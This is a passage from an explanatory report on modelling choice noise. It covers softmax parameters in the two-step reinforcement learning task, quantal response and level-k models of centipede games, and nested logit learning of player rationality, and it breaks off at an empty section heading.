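On each trial, the participant picks one of two symbols, which leads to one of two states, each a screen with its own pair of options. Symbol 1 leads to state 1 on 70% of trials and to state 2 on the rest, and symbol 2 has the opposite odds. The participant then picks one of the two options and wins either a coin or nothing. Each of the four options has its own chance of paying out, which drifts slowly and at random between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning. Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults for 201 trials each and allowed two seconds for each choice. The participants knew that each symbol usually led to one state, but had to discover which.

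Rare transitions help distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose a participant picks symbol 1, reaches state 2 through a rare transition, and wins. A participant who simply repeats choices that led to a reward will pick symbol 1 again. Psychologists call this model-free learning because it needs no model of the task. A participant who plans, which is called model-based learning, will be more inclined to pick symbol 2, because it is more likely to lead back to the winning option. Daw and colleagues found signs of both. People tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but how strongly they did so depended on whether the transition had been common or rare.

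### The hybrid learning model

The model assumes that each person learns in both ways at once and mixes the results. Eppinger, Walter and colleagues (2013), in *Of goals and habits*, give the equations. Let u_j be the learned value of second-stage option j. After picking symbol g, then option j, and receiving a reward r of 1 or 0, the person is surprised by the amount

d = r − u_j

and uses this to update the model-free value of the symbol, MF_g, and the value of the option:

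MF_g becomes MF_g + alpha1 (u_j − MF_g) + alpha1 × lambda × d

u_j becomes u_j + alpha2 × d

The learning rates alpha1 and alpha2 lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly new experience replaces old. Lambda sets how much the final reward affects the symbol directly. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* (2014) describes this direct effect as an update that skips a stage.

Planning uses the same option values but combines them through the transition odds:

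MB_g = 0.7 × [best u in the state g usually leads to] + 0.3 × [best u in the other state]

The person then mixes the two values with a weight w on planning, and chooses by softmax at both stages:

V_g = w × MB_g + (1 − w) × MF_g

P(g) is proportional to exp(beta1 (V_g + p × rep_g))

P(j|state) is proportional to exp(beta2 u_j)

Here rep_g is 1 if the person picked symbol g on the previous trial and 0 otherwise, so p is a bonus for repetition. The model has seven free parameters: two learning rates, two betas, lambda, w and p.

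The table shows what the model predicts for a person who starts with every value at 0.5. It uses the median estimates from Daw and colleagues, which are 0.54 for alpha1, 0.42 for alpha2, 0.57 for lambda, 0.11 for p and 5.19 for beta1. Their median w was 0.39.

| Previous trial | Repeats symbol, planning only (w = 1) | Repeats symbol, model-free only (w = 0) | Repeats symbol, w = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
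| Reward after common transition | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| Reward after rare transition | 53% | 80% | 71% |
| No reward after common transition | 64% | 44% | 52% |
| No reward after rare transition | 64% | 44% | 52% |

The planner reacts to a win but not to a loss, because planning counts only the best option in each state. When a loss lowers one option in a state from 0.5 to 0.29, the other is still worth 0.5. Because the hybrid model uses this best-option rule instead of the inclusive value, it isn't strictly a nested logit, even for a pure planner with no repetition bonus.

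### Which stage is noisier

Eppinger and colleagues report both betas for 56 younger adults, aged 20 to 30, and 60 older adults, aged 56 to 78. They divided each age group in half by working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. Everyone did the task twice, once with payout chances between 25% and 75% and once with the full range from 0% to 100%. The table lists the medians. The last column is beta1 times w, a rough measure of how strongly planned value influences the first choice.

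| Group and range of payout chances | beta1 | beta2 | w | beta1 × w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, lower memory, narrow | 3.91 | 4.71 | 0.57 | 2.2 |
| Younger, lower memory, wide | 5.12 | 4.02 | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| Younger, higher memory, narrow | 7.63 | 4.82 | 0.61 | 4.7 |
| Younger, higher memory, wide | 9.99 | 4.59 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| Older, lower memory, narrow | 5.83 | 2.92 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| Older, lower memory, wide | 6.12 | 3.36 | 0.35 | 2.1 |
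| Older, higher memory, narrow | 3.62 | 2.69 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Older, higher memory, wide | 6.32 | 3.75 | 0.11 | 0.7 |

In seven of the eight rows beta1 is larger than beta2, so second-stage choices are noisier for a given difference in value. The ratio beta1/beta2 runs from 0.8 to 2.2. Two other studies fall within that range, both with a ratio of 1.4. Daw and colleagues found medians of 5.19 for beta1 and 3.69 for beta2, and *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning* (2014) reports means of 5.00 and 3.63 for 27 people. A static random utility model would not allow these ratios, but the hybrid model does.

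First choices are nevertheless harder to predict than second choices. In *Gambling Environment Exposure Increases Temporal Discounting but Improves Model-Based Control*, Wagner, Mathar and Peters (2022) gave a version of the task to 29 regular slot-machine gamblers. Their best model, which also accounts for response times, predicted about 73% of first choices and 81% of second choices.

The transition odds help to explain how this can happen when beta1 is the larger parameter. Each symbol can lead to either state, so the planned values of the two symbols differ by only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the difference between the best options in the two states. If those options are worth 0.7 and 0.5, the planned values differ by 0.08, and a pure planner with a beta1 of 5.19 picks the better symbol 60% of the time. When choosing directly between the two options, the same person picks the better one 68%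 of the time, even with a beta2 of only 3.69, because their values differ by 0.2.

The mixture of learning systems also complicates the comparison. In seven of the table's eight rows, beta1 × w (last column) is below beta2, so planned value influences the first choice less strongly than learned value influences the second. In Daw and colleagues' data, beta1 × w is about 2.0 and beta2 is 3.69. Whether the first stage is more or less precise than the second depends on whether following model-free values counts as precision, since those values can be a poor guide to what a symbol will pay.

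Comparing the two payout ranges gives a rough test of whether people have a fixed limit on information at each stage. If they do, a wider spread of values should lower beta. Instead, median beta1 is higher with the wider range in all four groups, while median beta2 is higher in two and lower in two. These are only differences between medians, and Eppinger and colleagues report no significant effect of the range on either beta, so the comparison doesn't support a fixed limit but doesn't rule one out.

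### What else could lower beta1

The payment fixes what a coin is worth, but the analyst never observes what the person has learned. Any mistake the analyst makes about that learning can distort the estimate of beta1, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the person chose carelessly between symbols whose values they knew.

Participants may misjudge the transition odds. If a pure planner believes they are 60 to 40 instead of 70 to 30, the planned values differ by only 0.2 times the difference in value between the states, half the correct figure. An analyst who assumes that the person knows the true odds will then estimate beta1 at half its true value. Eppinger and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by explaining the odds and having participants practise the transitions 20 times without rewards.

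Slow learning can look much like a low beta. Suppose two options each have a value of 0.5, and a person chooses one and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a beta of 2, the values then differ by 0.25, and the log odds of repeating the choice are 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.25 and a beta of 4, the difference is only 0.125, but the log odds are still 0.5. The effect of one reward on the next choice therefore depends only on the product of learning rate and beta. To separate them, the analyst needs to measure how quickly a reward's influence fades over later trials, because it fades more slowly when the learning rate is low.

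A related problem appeared in real data when Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) trained 20 people on the task in five weekly sessions (*No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*). The usual analysis, which measures only how the last trial affects the next first-stage choice, suggested that training had weakened model-free control. The fitted learning model showed lower learning rates at both stages, but no change in either learning system or in beta2.

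To find out why the two analyses disagreed, Grosskurth and colleagues simulated 1,000 people while changing one parameter at a time. The usual sign of planning, an effect of reward that depends on the transition, also grew when only beta2 or the second learning rate increased. Part of the reason is probably the best-option rule, under which a reward changes the plan only if it changes the value of the best option in a state. A person with a high beta2 picks that option more often. A change at the second stage can therefore look like a change in how someone makes the first choice.

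The estimate of beta1 also depends on the assumed valuation rule. For example, one state might have options worth 0.7 and 0.3, and another might have two options worth 0.55 each. Under the best-option rule, the states differ in value by 0.15. For a planner with a beta2 of 3.69 who allows for their own errors, the difference is only 0.076 under the mean-value rule and 0.018 under the inclusive value. If all choices were of this kind, an analyst who assumed the best-option rule would estimate beta1 at about half its true value for a planner who used the mean-value rule, and about an eighth for one who used the inclusive value.

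People may also have reasons for a first choice that the model leaves out. Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025), in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, reanalysed data from 39 men who did a version with varying amounts of reward and from 100 people who did the original version online. They added to the hybrid model a habit of repeating choices that reaches back further than the last trial, and a bonus for symbols that lead to neglected options. They measured an option's neglect by the number of other options the person had tried since last choosing it. The bonus allows for someone picking the less rewarding symbol to find out whether an old option has improved, a choice the standard model can only treat as noise.

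The version with both additions fitted best in both data sets, but a version with only the longer habit described the data about equally well. The evidence for deliberate exploration is therefore weaker than the evidence for habit, although the estimated effect of exploration on first choices was consistently positive. Animals' choices also depart from the standard model. In *Combined model-free and model-sensitive reinforcement learning in non-human primates* (2020), the model reproduced the strong influence of the previous trial only when it included extra terms for each combination of transition and reward level.

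### One coefficient for each learning system

In the original model, beta1 and w jointly determine how each kind of learning affects the first choice. Grosskurth and colleagues compared eight variants and preferred one that gives each learning system its own coefficient:

P(g) is proportional to exp(b_MB × MB_g + b_MF × MF_g + a bonus for repetition)

The second stage keeps its separate beta2. The two forms are related by

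b_MB = beta1 × w and b_MF = beta1 × (1 − w)

so beta1 is the sum of the two coefficients and w is the share that belongs to planning.

The new form makes changes easier to interpret. Suppose tiredness lowers b_MB from 3 to 1 while b_MF stays at 2. In the old form, beta1 falls from 5 to 3 and w falls from 0.6 to 0.33, which makes the person look noisier in general as well as less inclined to plan. The new form shows that only planning has weakened. It also avoids having to estimate w for people who choose symbols almost at random. Their beta1 is near zero, so w hardly affects their choices and the data cannot determine it.

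Wagner and colleagues used this form to compare the gamblers' choices in a café with those in a slot-machine venue. The model-free coefficient was 1.14 lower in the venue, and the planning coefficient was 1.08 higher. The evidence for the fall in model-free control was strong, but a rise in planning was only four times as likely as a fall. The two changes nearly cancel when added, so a single beta1 would not have shown a shift from model-free control to planning.

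The model comparison does not show that people have two kinds of noise at the first stage, though. Both forms have seven parameters, and each can reproduce the other's choice probabilities exactly for any one person. Their scores can differ because Grosskurth and colleagues judged each variant by its average fit over an assumed distribution of parameters across people. A bell curve for b_MB and b_MF, after a change of scale, implies a different population from a bell curve for beta1 and w. The winning form describes variation across people better than the original does.

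The early comparisons also do not establish that the stages need separate betas. Daw and colleagues tested the hybrid model against planning alone, model-free learning alone, and hybrids with lambda fixed at 0 or 1. The full hybrid did best, but all these models allowed two betas. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, considered simpler versions. They tested 18 men once on L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels in the brain, and once on a placebo. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had one beta for both stages, but it also had a single learning rate and no lambda, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second beta. When Wunderlich and colleagues tried separate betas and learning rates, they also found no effect of the drug on noise.

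Newer work has mostly changed other parts of the model, and direct comparisons of shared and stage-specific betas are still hard to find. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025) keeps a separate beta2 in one model of the original task, but makes the values of the two options in a state exact opposites, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Starting from zero, a single reward then creates twice as large a difference in value as it would if only the chosen option's value changed, so the same choices imply half the beta2. Estimates from models with different learning rules are therefore not comparable, even when the task and payment are the same.

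### How precisely the data determine each beta

Researchers check a model of this kind with a parameter-recovery test. They simulate choices from known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and see whether the estimates match the known values. The simulation by Grosskurth and colleagues shows only how each parameter affects the usual measures of behaviour, and they caution that one can't infer the parameters from those measures.

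Recovery is likely to be difficult at the first stage, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a pure planner has a beta1 of 5.19 and a beta2 of 3.69, and the best options in the two states always differ in value by 0.2, as do the two options within each state. Even if the analyst knew all the values, 201 trials would leave a standard error of about 1.8 on beta1 and 0.75 on beta2. The true difference between the betas is 1.5, but the standard error of the estimated difference is nearly 2, so one person's data would rarely show which stage was noisier. In practice the analyst must also estimate the learning rates and other parameters, which adds to the uncertainty.

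Changing the task can make the estimate of beta1 more precise. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026) uses 500 trials and transition odds of 80 to 20, which make the planned values of the symbols differ by 0.6 times the difference between the states instead of 0.4 times. With the same betas and values as before, the standard error of beta1 would fall from 1.8 to about 0.8, mostly because there are more trials.

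Over five sessions, Grosskurth and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.83 for b_MB, 0.85 for b_MF and 0.71 for beta2, where 1 would mean that differences between people are perfectly stable. These figures are for the average of all five sessions. Converting them to a single session with the standard formula gives about 0.49, 0.53 and 0.33, and the last is poor by the thresholds Grosskurth and colleagues use. A researcher who compares individuals on beta2 after one session will mostly be comparing measurement error and passing changes.

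Wunderlich and colleagues found no significant correlations across people between their estimated parameters. This is reassuring about their simpler model, but it doesn't rule out trade-offs such as the one between learning rate and beta. These trade-offs concern how well different parameter values fit the same person's choices, and two parameters can be hard to separate in every individual even if their estimates are uncorrelated across the group.

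### How much of the noise is really random

Even a precise estimate of beta does not show how much of the unexplained choice is random and how much follows a pattern that the model misses. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, studied this question with recurrent neural networks, which learn to predict the next choice from earlier ones without a theory of how people decide. If such a network predicts a person's choices much better than the hybrid model does, the model is missing a pattern, but if the network does no better, the remaining errors are more likely to be random.

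Ger and colleagues first tried this on 300 simulated participants. A third followed the hybrid model, and the rest followed one of two other rules. The network predicted first choices better than any model except the one that had generated them. Comparing its predictions with those of an assumed model correctly showed whether that model was right for a given participant in 86% of cases. Logistic regression, a simpler method, did so in 70%.

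They also found that the best length of training was a second sign of randomness. A network that trains for too long starts to fit chance patterns in the data, and its predictions of new choices get worse. This happened sooner with noisier participants, and the correlation between the amount of noise and the best length of training was between −0.62 and −0.74, depending on the rule.

Ger and colleagues then analysed data from 54 people who had done the two-step task three times over about 18 months. The hybrid model predicted the choices of people with lower IQ scores less well. The network predicted everyone's choices somewhat better than the hybrid model, so part of what the hybrid model treats as noise follows a pattern. But the improvement was about the same at all IQ levels, which suggests that the hybrid model missed no more of the pattern in lower-scoring people's choices, and that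 those choices were more random. The best length of training was also shorter for the lower-scoring half (227 rounds on average) than for the higher-scoring half (333), which fits this explanation. Because the network was trained on the first session and tested on later ones, some of the apparent randomness could come from people changing their approach between sessions.

The method measures how random choices are, but not where in the decision the randomness arises. Ger and colleagues mention that people may know the values and choose between them erratically, which is what a low beta describes, or may update the values themselves inaccurately. In the two-step task, an error in updating a second-stage option would affect both stages, because the planned values of the first-stage symbols depend on the learned values of the second-stage options. A person with noisy learning could therefore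 seem to have a low beta1 and beta2 even if they always chose the option that seemed best to them.

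## Games in which players move more than once

In a game, another player moves between a player's two choices, where the two-step task has a chance event. A good first move therefore depends on how erratic the other player is likely to be, as well as on the first player's own later mistakes.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended noisy choice to games of this kind with a concept they called agent quantal response equilibrium. It treats every decision point as if a separate agent, with the payoffs of the player who moves there, made the choice. The agent takes action a with probability proportional to

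exp(beta × [expected payoff after a])

The expectation accounts for the noise in all later moves, including the player's own. Every agent knows how noisy the others are, which makes this an equilibrium. The same beta, which game theorists call lambda, usually applies to every player and every move.

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) explains that when players move in turn and see all earlier moves, one can solve the model backwards. The last mover's choice is an ordinary softmax over known payoffs. Its probabilities determine the expected payoffs for the move before, and so on back to the first move. Each earlier mover therefore values the next player's noisy choice at its expected payoff. A nested logit uses the inclusive value instead, so this model isn't a nested logit even when the betas differ between stages.

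### A four-move game with one beta

The standard test is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. In the four-move version, taking pays the following amounts in dollars:

| Move | Who moves | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | B | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | A | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | B | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | | 6.40 | 1.60 |

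At move 4, B earns more by taking. If A expects this, A should take at move 3. By the same reasoning, B should take at move 2 and A should take at move 1, which ends the game with a total of 50 cents for the two players.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the first experiment on the centipede game, and people behaved quite differently from the equilibrium prediction that the first player takes immediately. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (Westveld and Hoff, 2010) describes the four-move sessions. The 58 students came from Pasadena Community College and Caltech. Each kept the role of A or B throughout and played nine or ten games for money, each against a new opponent. Only 7% of the 281 games ended at the first move. Of the games that reached each later move, 38% ended at move 2, 64% at move 3 and 75% at move 4.

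In an erratum to their 1998 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey (2015) give 1.70 per dollar as the best single beta for these games. The calculation below uses that value.

- At move 4, B gains 1.60 by taking and does so with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.70 × 1.60)) = 0.938.
- At move 3, passing gives A 0.80 with probability 0.938 and 6.40 otherwise, or 1.15 on average. Taking gives 1.60, so A takes with probability 0.684.
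- At move 2, passing gives B 0.40 if A takes next and 3.10 on average if A passes, or 1.25 overall. This is more than the 0.80 from taking, so B takes with probability only 0.316.
- At move 1, passing is worth 1.06 to A and taking 0.40. A takes with probability 0.246.

A selfish player who knows that others make mistakes can have good reason to pass early. The model reproduces the rise in taking from move to move, but it predicts far too much taking at the first move and too little passing at the last move.

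### A beta for each player

Westveld and Hoff gave A and B separate betas and let both grow as players gained experience. Their estimates are 3.28 for A and 1.08 for B at the start, with growth of about 3.5% per game. Halfway through a session, A's beta is then about 3.95 and B's about 1.30. Repeating the calculation with those two values gives a much closer match:

| Probability of taking | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
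|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 7% | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| One beta of 1.70 | 25% | 32% | 68% | 94% |
| A 3.95, B 1.30 | 7% | 35% | 67% | 89% |

With learning in both models, the log-likelihood is −380.2 when the players have separate betas and −417.8 when they share one. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 75, against a threshold of 3.84, but this overstates the evidence because the same students made repeated choices.

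Learning accounts for little of the improvement. Holding the betas at 3.95 and 1.30 for all games gives a log-likelihood of −387.1, compared with −424.9 for a single beta of 1.70. A model that matched all four average rates perfectly would have a log-likelihood of −382.3.

The difference between the players is harder to interpret. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, so the A players are unlikely to have been three times as careful as the B players. More probably, B's beta is low because B makes the last move, where a quarter of the players gave up money by passing. If some of them passed out of generosity, their generosity appears as noise in the model.

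A higher beta does not always bring a player closer to the textbook solution either. If B is erratic, passing has the higher expected payoff for A, so a more precise A takes less often at move 1. Westveld and Hoff compare this to a chess expert who plays differently against a beginner than against another expert.

Westveld and Hoff also fitted a version in which each student has an individual beta and learning rate, and knows only the average for the other role. Precision probably rose with experience for 22 of the 29 A players but only 13 of the 29 B players. This version still failed to capture how much the B players differed, and they suggest adding a group of altruists to the model.

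### A beta for each move

No published study of the centipede game appears to have estimated a free beta for each move, but the observed take rates allow a rough calculation. If players correctly expected how others would play later, the later take rates determine the value of passing. The beta for a move is then the log odds of taking divided by how much more taking is worth than passing.

| Move | Value of taking | Value of passing | Observed taking | Implied beta |
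|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 7% | 3.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 38% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 64% | −1.03 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 75% | 0.70 |

The negative number at move 3 means that no choice of positive betas can match all four rates. So many B players passed at the last move that A players would have earned more on average by passing at move 3, but most of them took. When there are two options, any positive beta makes a player more likely to choose the one with the higher average payoff.

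Sampling error could be responsible. Passing at move 3 has the higher expected payoff if more than 14% of B players pass at move 4. Of the 57 who reached that move, 14 (25%) passed, which is only about two standard errors above the threshold. Risk aversion would also make taking at move 3 sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with behavior at move 2, where 62% of B players passed even though logarithmic utility implies a slight preference for taking.

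Separate betas for all four moves could improve the fit only a little. Without a learning effect, the log-likelihood can't rise above −382.3, which is at most 4.8 higher than the two-beta values. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the two extra parameters would therefore be at most 9.7, and the threshold for significance is 5.99. Requiring positive betas would probably reduce the statistic.

Extra freedom in the noise can also make a theory untestable. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that quantal response can fit any behaviour in a one-shot game if the random terms may have a different distribution for each action. Goeree and colleagues respond that applied work rules this out by assuming that the terms are independent and identically distributed. Separate betas for each move keep that assumption within the move, so the model can still fail, as it does at move 3.

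### Precision and the size of the stakes

The payoffs double at each move, and in a softmax, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling beta. Choices should therefore become much more precise towards the end. In the six-move version of the 1992 experiment, where the pot grows to four times its size in the four-move version, the best single beta is only 0.61, about a third of the four-move estimate.

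Goeree and colleagues therefore also try a rule in which the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to a power. This is a softmax over the logarithm of expected payoff, so players are half as sensitive to an extra dollar when the payoffs double. The rule lets the error rate change from move to move without extra parameters.

Proportional sensitivity was fitted to both games with a single power of 1.16. Calculated from the paper's rounded take rates, its log-likelihood is about −426 for the four-move game and −495 for the six-move game. The usual softmax has log-likelihoods of −424.9 and −534.0, even with a separate beta for each game. Proportional sensitivity therefore fits the short game no better and the long game clearly better, though it still predicts that 5% of players take at the first of six moves, where fewer than 1% did.

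Compte (2023) gives another reason for beta to differ between games. When players repeatedly adjust to each other, high precision can keep their behaviour from settling down. Compte starts from the lowest precision and raises it until learning would become unstable, so the limit depends on the game's structure.

Fitted betas for language models raise the same issue of scale. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) analysed 1,855 interactions among seven models. They warn against comparing betas across games with different payoffs, and note that the text-generation randomness setting also affects the estimated beta. A simple bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as every quantal response model they tested.

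### Altruists and shallow thinkers

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained passing in the centipede game by uncertainty about altruism. If a few players are altruists who always pass, a selfish player may pass early, hoping that the opponent is an altruist or will mistake the player for one. Altruists also make up a larger share of the players who reach the late moves, because selfish players are more likely to end the game earlier.

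In the model with noise and altruists, the estimated share of altruists is 4% in the four-move game and 3% in the six-move game. Its log-likelihoods, −402.5 and −454.4, are far better than those of the model with noise and a single beta. *A Payoff Uncertainty Explanation of Results in Experimental Centipede Games* (Zauner, 1999) instead assumes that players have private, normally distributed variations in payoffs. The log-likelihoods of that model, −418.3 and −506.4, fall between those of the other two. In the four-move game, a model with separate betas for A and B fits better than all three, even without learning.

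To rule out altruism as a reason for passing, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Constant-sum Centipede Games*, kept the total payoff fixed, so that passing could not make both players better off. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010) describe the experiment in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*. The players divided $3.20, and the split started equal and became more unequal with each pass. Both selfish and fair-minded players should have stopped at once. In the first round of the six-move version, 28% of games ended at the first move and 55% at the second. Quantal response described play better than a learning model in eight of nine sessions. Altruism can't explain why players passed in this experiment, although it could still contribute to passing when the total payoff grows.

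Kawagoe and Takizawa propose that people reason only a few steps ahead. In their level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level gives the best response to the level just below. They used only data from the first round, before anyone could learn from earlier games. Nobody took at the first move in the first round of either 1992 game. The level-k model predicted these data consistently better than quantal response, with or without altruists.

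Experiments with chess players suggest that beliefs about the opponent matter. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that grandmasters took at once and that other players took earlier against stronger opponents. But according to Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, Steven Levitt and colleagues found that people who reasoned backwards successfully in other games did not necessarily do so in the centipede game.

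Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games in which the rival theories predict different choices. Participants submitted complete plans and got no feedback between games. In most of the games, only about 10% of participants ended the game at the first move. The analysis allowed different people to follow different models. It classified most of those who departed from the textbook solution under either level-k thinking or quantal response. Altruism and other social preferences explained very little. A beta fitted to everyone would therefore partly reflect how many people follow a rule other than quantal response.

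Two further experiments suggest that players' planning is limited. *Representation Effects in the Centipede Game* made the payoffs harder to read, and players passed for longer. In a two-player race game, Rampal (2022) found that limited foresight, combined with uncertainty about the opponent's foresight, fitted the data better than quantal response or a dynamic version of level-k. Unlike a low beta, short foresight lets a player evaluate the next few moves precisely while ignoring later ones.

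### Deciding on the spot or planning in advance

In a six-move game, each player has up to three decisions. An experimenter can let players decide as they go, or ask them to choose one of four plans at the start: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or always pass. The textbook solution is the same either way, but quantal response predicts a difference, because noise affects a single choice among four plans differently from a series of choices between taking and passing. At beta = 0, players take at the first opportunity half the time if they decide as they go, and a quarter of the time if they choose a plan.

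A second difference arises at moves that the game rarely reaches. If the game will probably end before move 6, a player who plans ahead gains little from a good decision there, so the softmax makes errors at that move likely. But a player who is actually at move 6 faces the full difference in payoff.

*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 192 people at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine. Everyone played six games under three methods: deciding on the spot, choosing one of the four plans, and stating an action for each of their three moves, including moves that their own earlier choices would rule out. On average, the games ended at move 3.86 when players decided on the spot, 4.00 when they chose a plan, and 3.86 when they stated every action. Players stopped significantly later when choosing a plan than under either other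 method, but only by about a seventh of a move.

A model of shallow reasoning also predicts a shift in this direction. If people expect some opponents to choose at random, they should pass for longer in the four-plan format, because random opponents stop later there. Hu and colleagues chose three games in which this effect should have been large and three in which it should have been small, but the effects were no larger in the first group. After they added softmax noise to the model and calibrated it on pilot data, it correctly identified a different pair of games.

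The log-likelihoods also favour a combination of the two:

| Model | Parameters | On the spot | Four plans | Full statement | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response with one beta | 1 | −975 | −1,194 | −1,789 | −3,986 |
| Shallow reasoning without softmax noise | 1 | −1,009 | −1,311 | −1,939 | −4,270 |
| Shallow reasoning with softmax noise | 2 | −920 | −1,166 | −1,786 | −3,927 |

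Adding noise to shallow reasoning helps more than replacing equilibrium beliefs with shallow ones. Replacing the beliefs makes almost no difference for the full statement of actions. All the models with noise use one beta for the whole game, so the comparison doesn't show whether precision varies from move to move.

### Nested logit players in a game tree

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, combine the game tree with a true nested logit. In their games, one player's gain is the other's loss, and players may have hidden information, as in poker. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, such as all the hands an opponent might hold. Each information set h has its own beta_h. They write lambda for 1/beta, so a higher lambda means more noise, the reverse of the usual convention.

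For each action a, let x_a be the probability that the player's own choices lead to that action and include it. Let x_h be the probability that the player's earlier choices allow h to be reached. The x_a at h then add up to x_h, and the probability of choosing a once there is x_a/x_h. Write y for the opponent's probabilities. The equilibrium is the solution of

minimise over x, maximise over y: [expected payment from the first player to the second] + [sum over h of (1/beta_h) × sum over a of x_a log(x_a/x_h)] − [the same sum for the second player]

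The first player wants to pay little and the second wants to receive a lot. The inner sum is minus the entropy of the choice at h, multiplied by x_h, so both players also gain from being unpredictable, at a rate of 1/beta_h. If the opponent's behaviour is fixed, each player's objective is the nested logit objective from the start of the report, with a separate weight for each decision. The value of each information set is the inclusive value of its actions, and an action's value is its payoff plus the values of the player's information sets that can come next. The player chooses among the actions by applying softmax to their values with parameter beta_h.

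Chance and the opponent complicate the tree, because a player must plan for several possible hands. Ling and colleagues model this as a nested logit over complete plans, in which the player first decides what to do with hand 1, then with hand 2, and so on. The tree for hand 2 appears after every possible plan for hand 1, with the same parameters each time.

An analyst can also group actions within a single information set by adding an intermediate decision. For example, the player first chooses "bus" and then "red" or "blue". The analyst has to specify these groups in advance.

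Ling and colleagues require every parameter to be positive but do not restrict their order. The equilibrium is unique regardless of the order, because each entropy term is convex for any positive weight. An earlier beta can therefore exceed a later one, which is not possible under the usual random utility interpretation of nested logit.

When all the betas are equal, the solution is an ordinary quantal response equilibrium in which each player makes one noisy choice among complete plans. Separate betas allow behavior that changing the payoffs can't reproduce with a single beta. Suppose a strong player, with a high beta, plays rock-paper-scissors against a weak player, with a low one. The prize for winning depends on the winning action but is the same for both players. Their strategies will generally differ, whereas with a single beta they would be the same whatever the prizes.

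### Decisions that rarely come up

The betas in this model have a slightly different meaning from those in agent quantal response equilibrium. Ling and colleagues' equation weights the payoffs at an information set by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices allow play to reach it.

Suppose chance leads to a decision one time in ten, and the options there are worth 2 and 0. In Ling and colleagues' model, the player weights these values by the probability of reaching the decision, which gives 0.2 and 0. With a beta of 1, the player then picks the better option with probability 0.550. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, the player reacts to the full difference of 2 and picks it with probability 0.881. Ling and colleagues' player acts like someone who plans in advance and takes less care over unlikely cases.

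The player is equally precise at common and rare decisions only if beta_h rises as the decision becomes rarer. In this example, beta would have to be 10 to bring the probability back to 0.881. Comparing the raw parameters of two stages is therefore misleading without a correction for how often each decision comes up.

### Learning the parameters

The learning procedure starts with a guess for each lambda, which a neural network can supply from features such as a player's age. The computer solves the game and calculates the log loss, which is minus the log probability that the solution gives to the observed actions. It then works out how a small change in each lambda would change the loss, adjusts the lambdas slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with new data.

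The derivative is the difficult part, because changing one lambda changes both players' equilibrium strategies. Ling and colleagues differentiate the conditions that the equilibrium must satisfy. This gives a system of linear equations for how the whole solution changes, which they can use to calculate the effect on the loss without solving the game again for every small change.

An earlier version of the method, in which all the lambdas equalled 1, solved both the game and the linear system directly, which takes too long for a large tree. The new method alternates between the two players, computing a smoothed best response for each. One pass up the tree calculates inclusive values and softmax probabilities, and one pass down combines the probabilities along each path. Ling and colleagues show that the solution of the linear system also solves a problem in which one side minimises and the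 other maximises, so the same alternating method can find it. Each player's update in that problem takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

### Tests on artificial games

Ling and colleagues first tested speed. They generated games with random payoffs between −10 and 10 and lambdas between 0.9 and 1.1, and averaged the results over 50 trials. The new method was often more than ten times as fast as the old one, and its advantage grew with the size of the game. For a game of three rounds with 17 actions per player in each, the old method needed over 10 gigabytes of memory to calculate the derivatives, while the new one finished in under a minute.

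The next test used one-card poker, a simple game that rewards bluffing. Ling and colleagues let lambda depend on the betting so far but not on the card, which left four parameters to learn. Each was a multiple of a known feature of the players, plus a small constant. They simulated 2,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples from the model itself. After about 30 passes through the training data, the predictions were close to the best possible. The older method took nearly a hundred times as long to reach similar accuracy.

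These results show that the procedure can recover the parameters when the model is correct. The simulated players were programmed to follow the model, so the results are not evidence about how people play.

### Tests on people guessing cards

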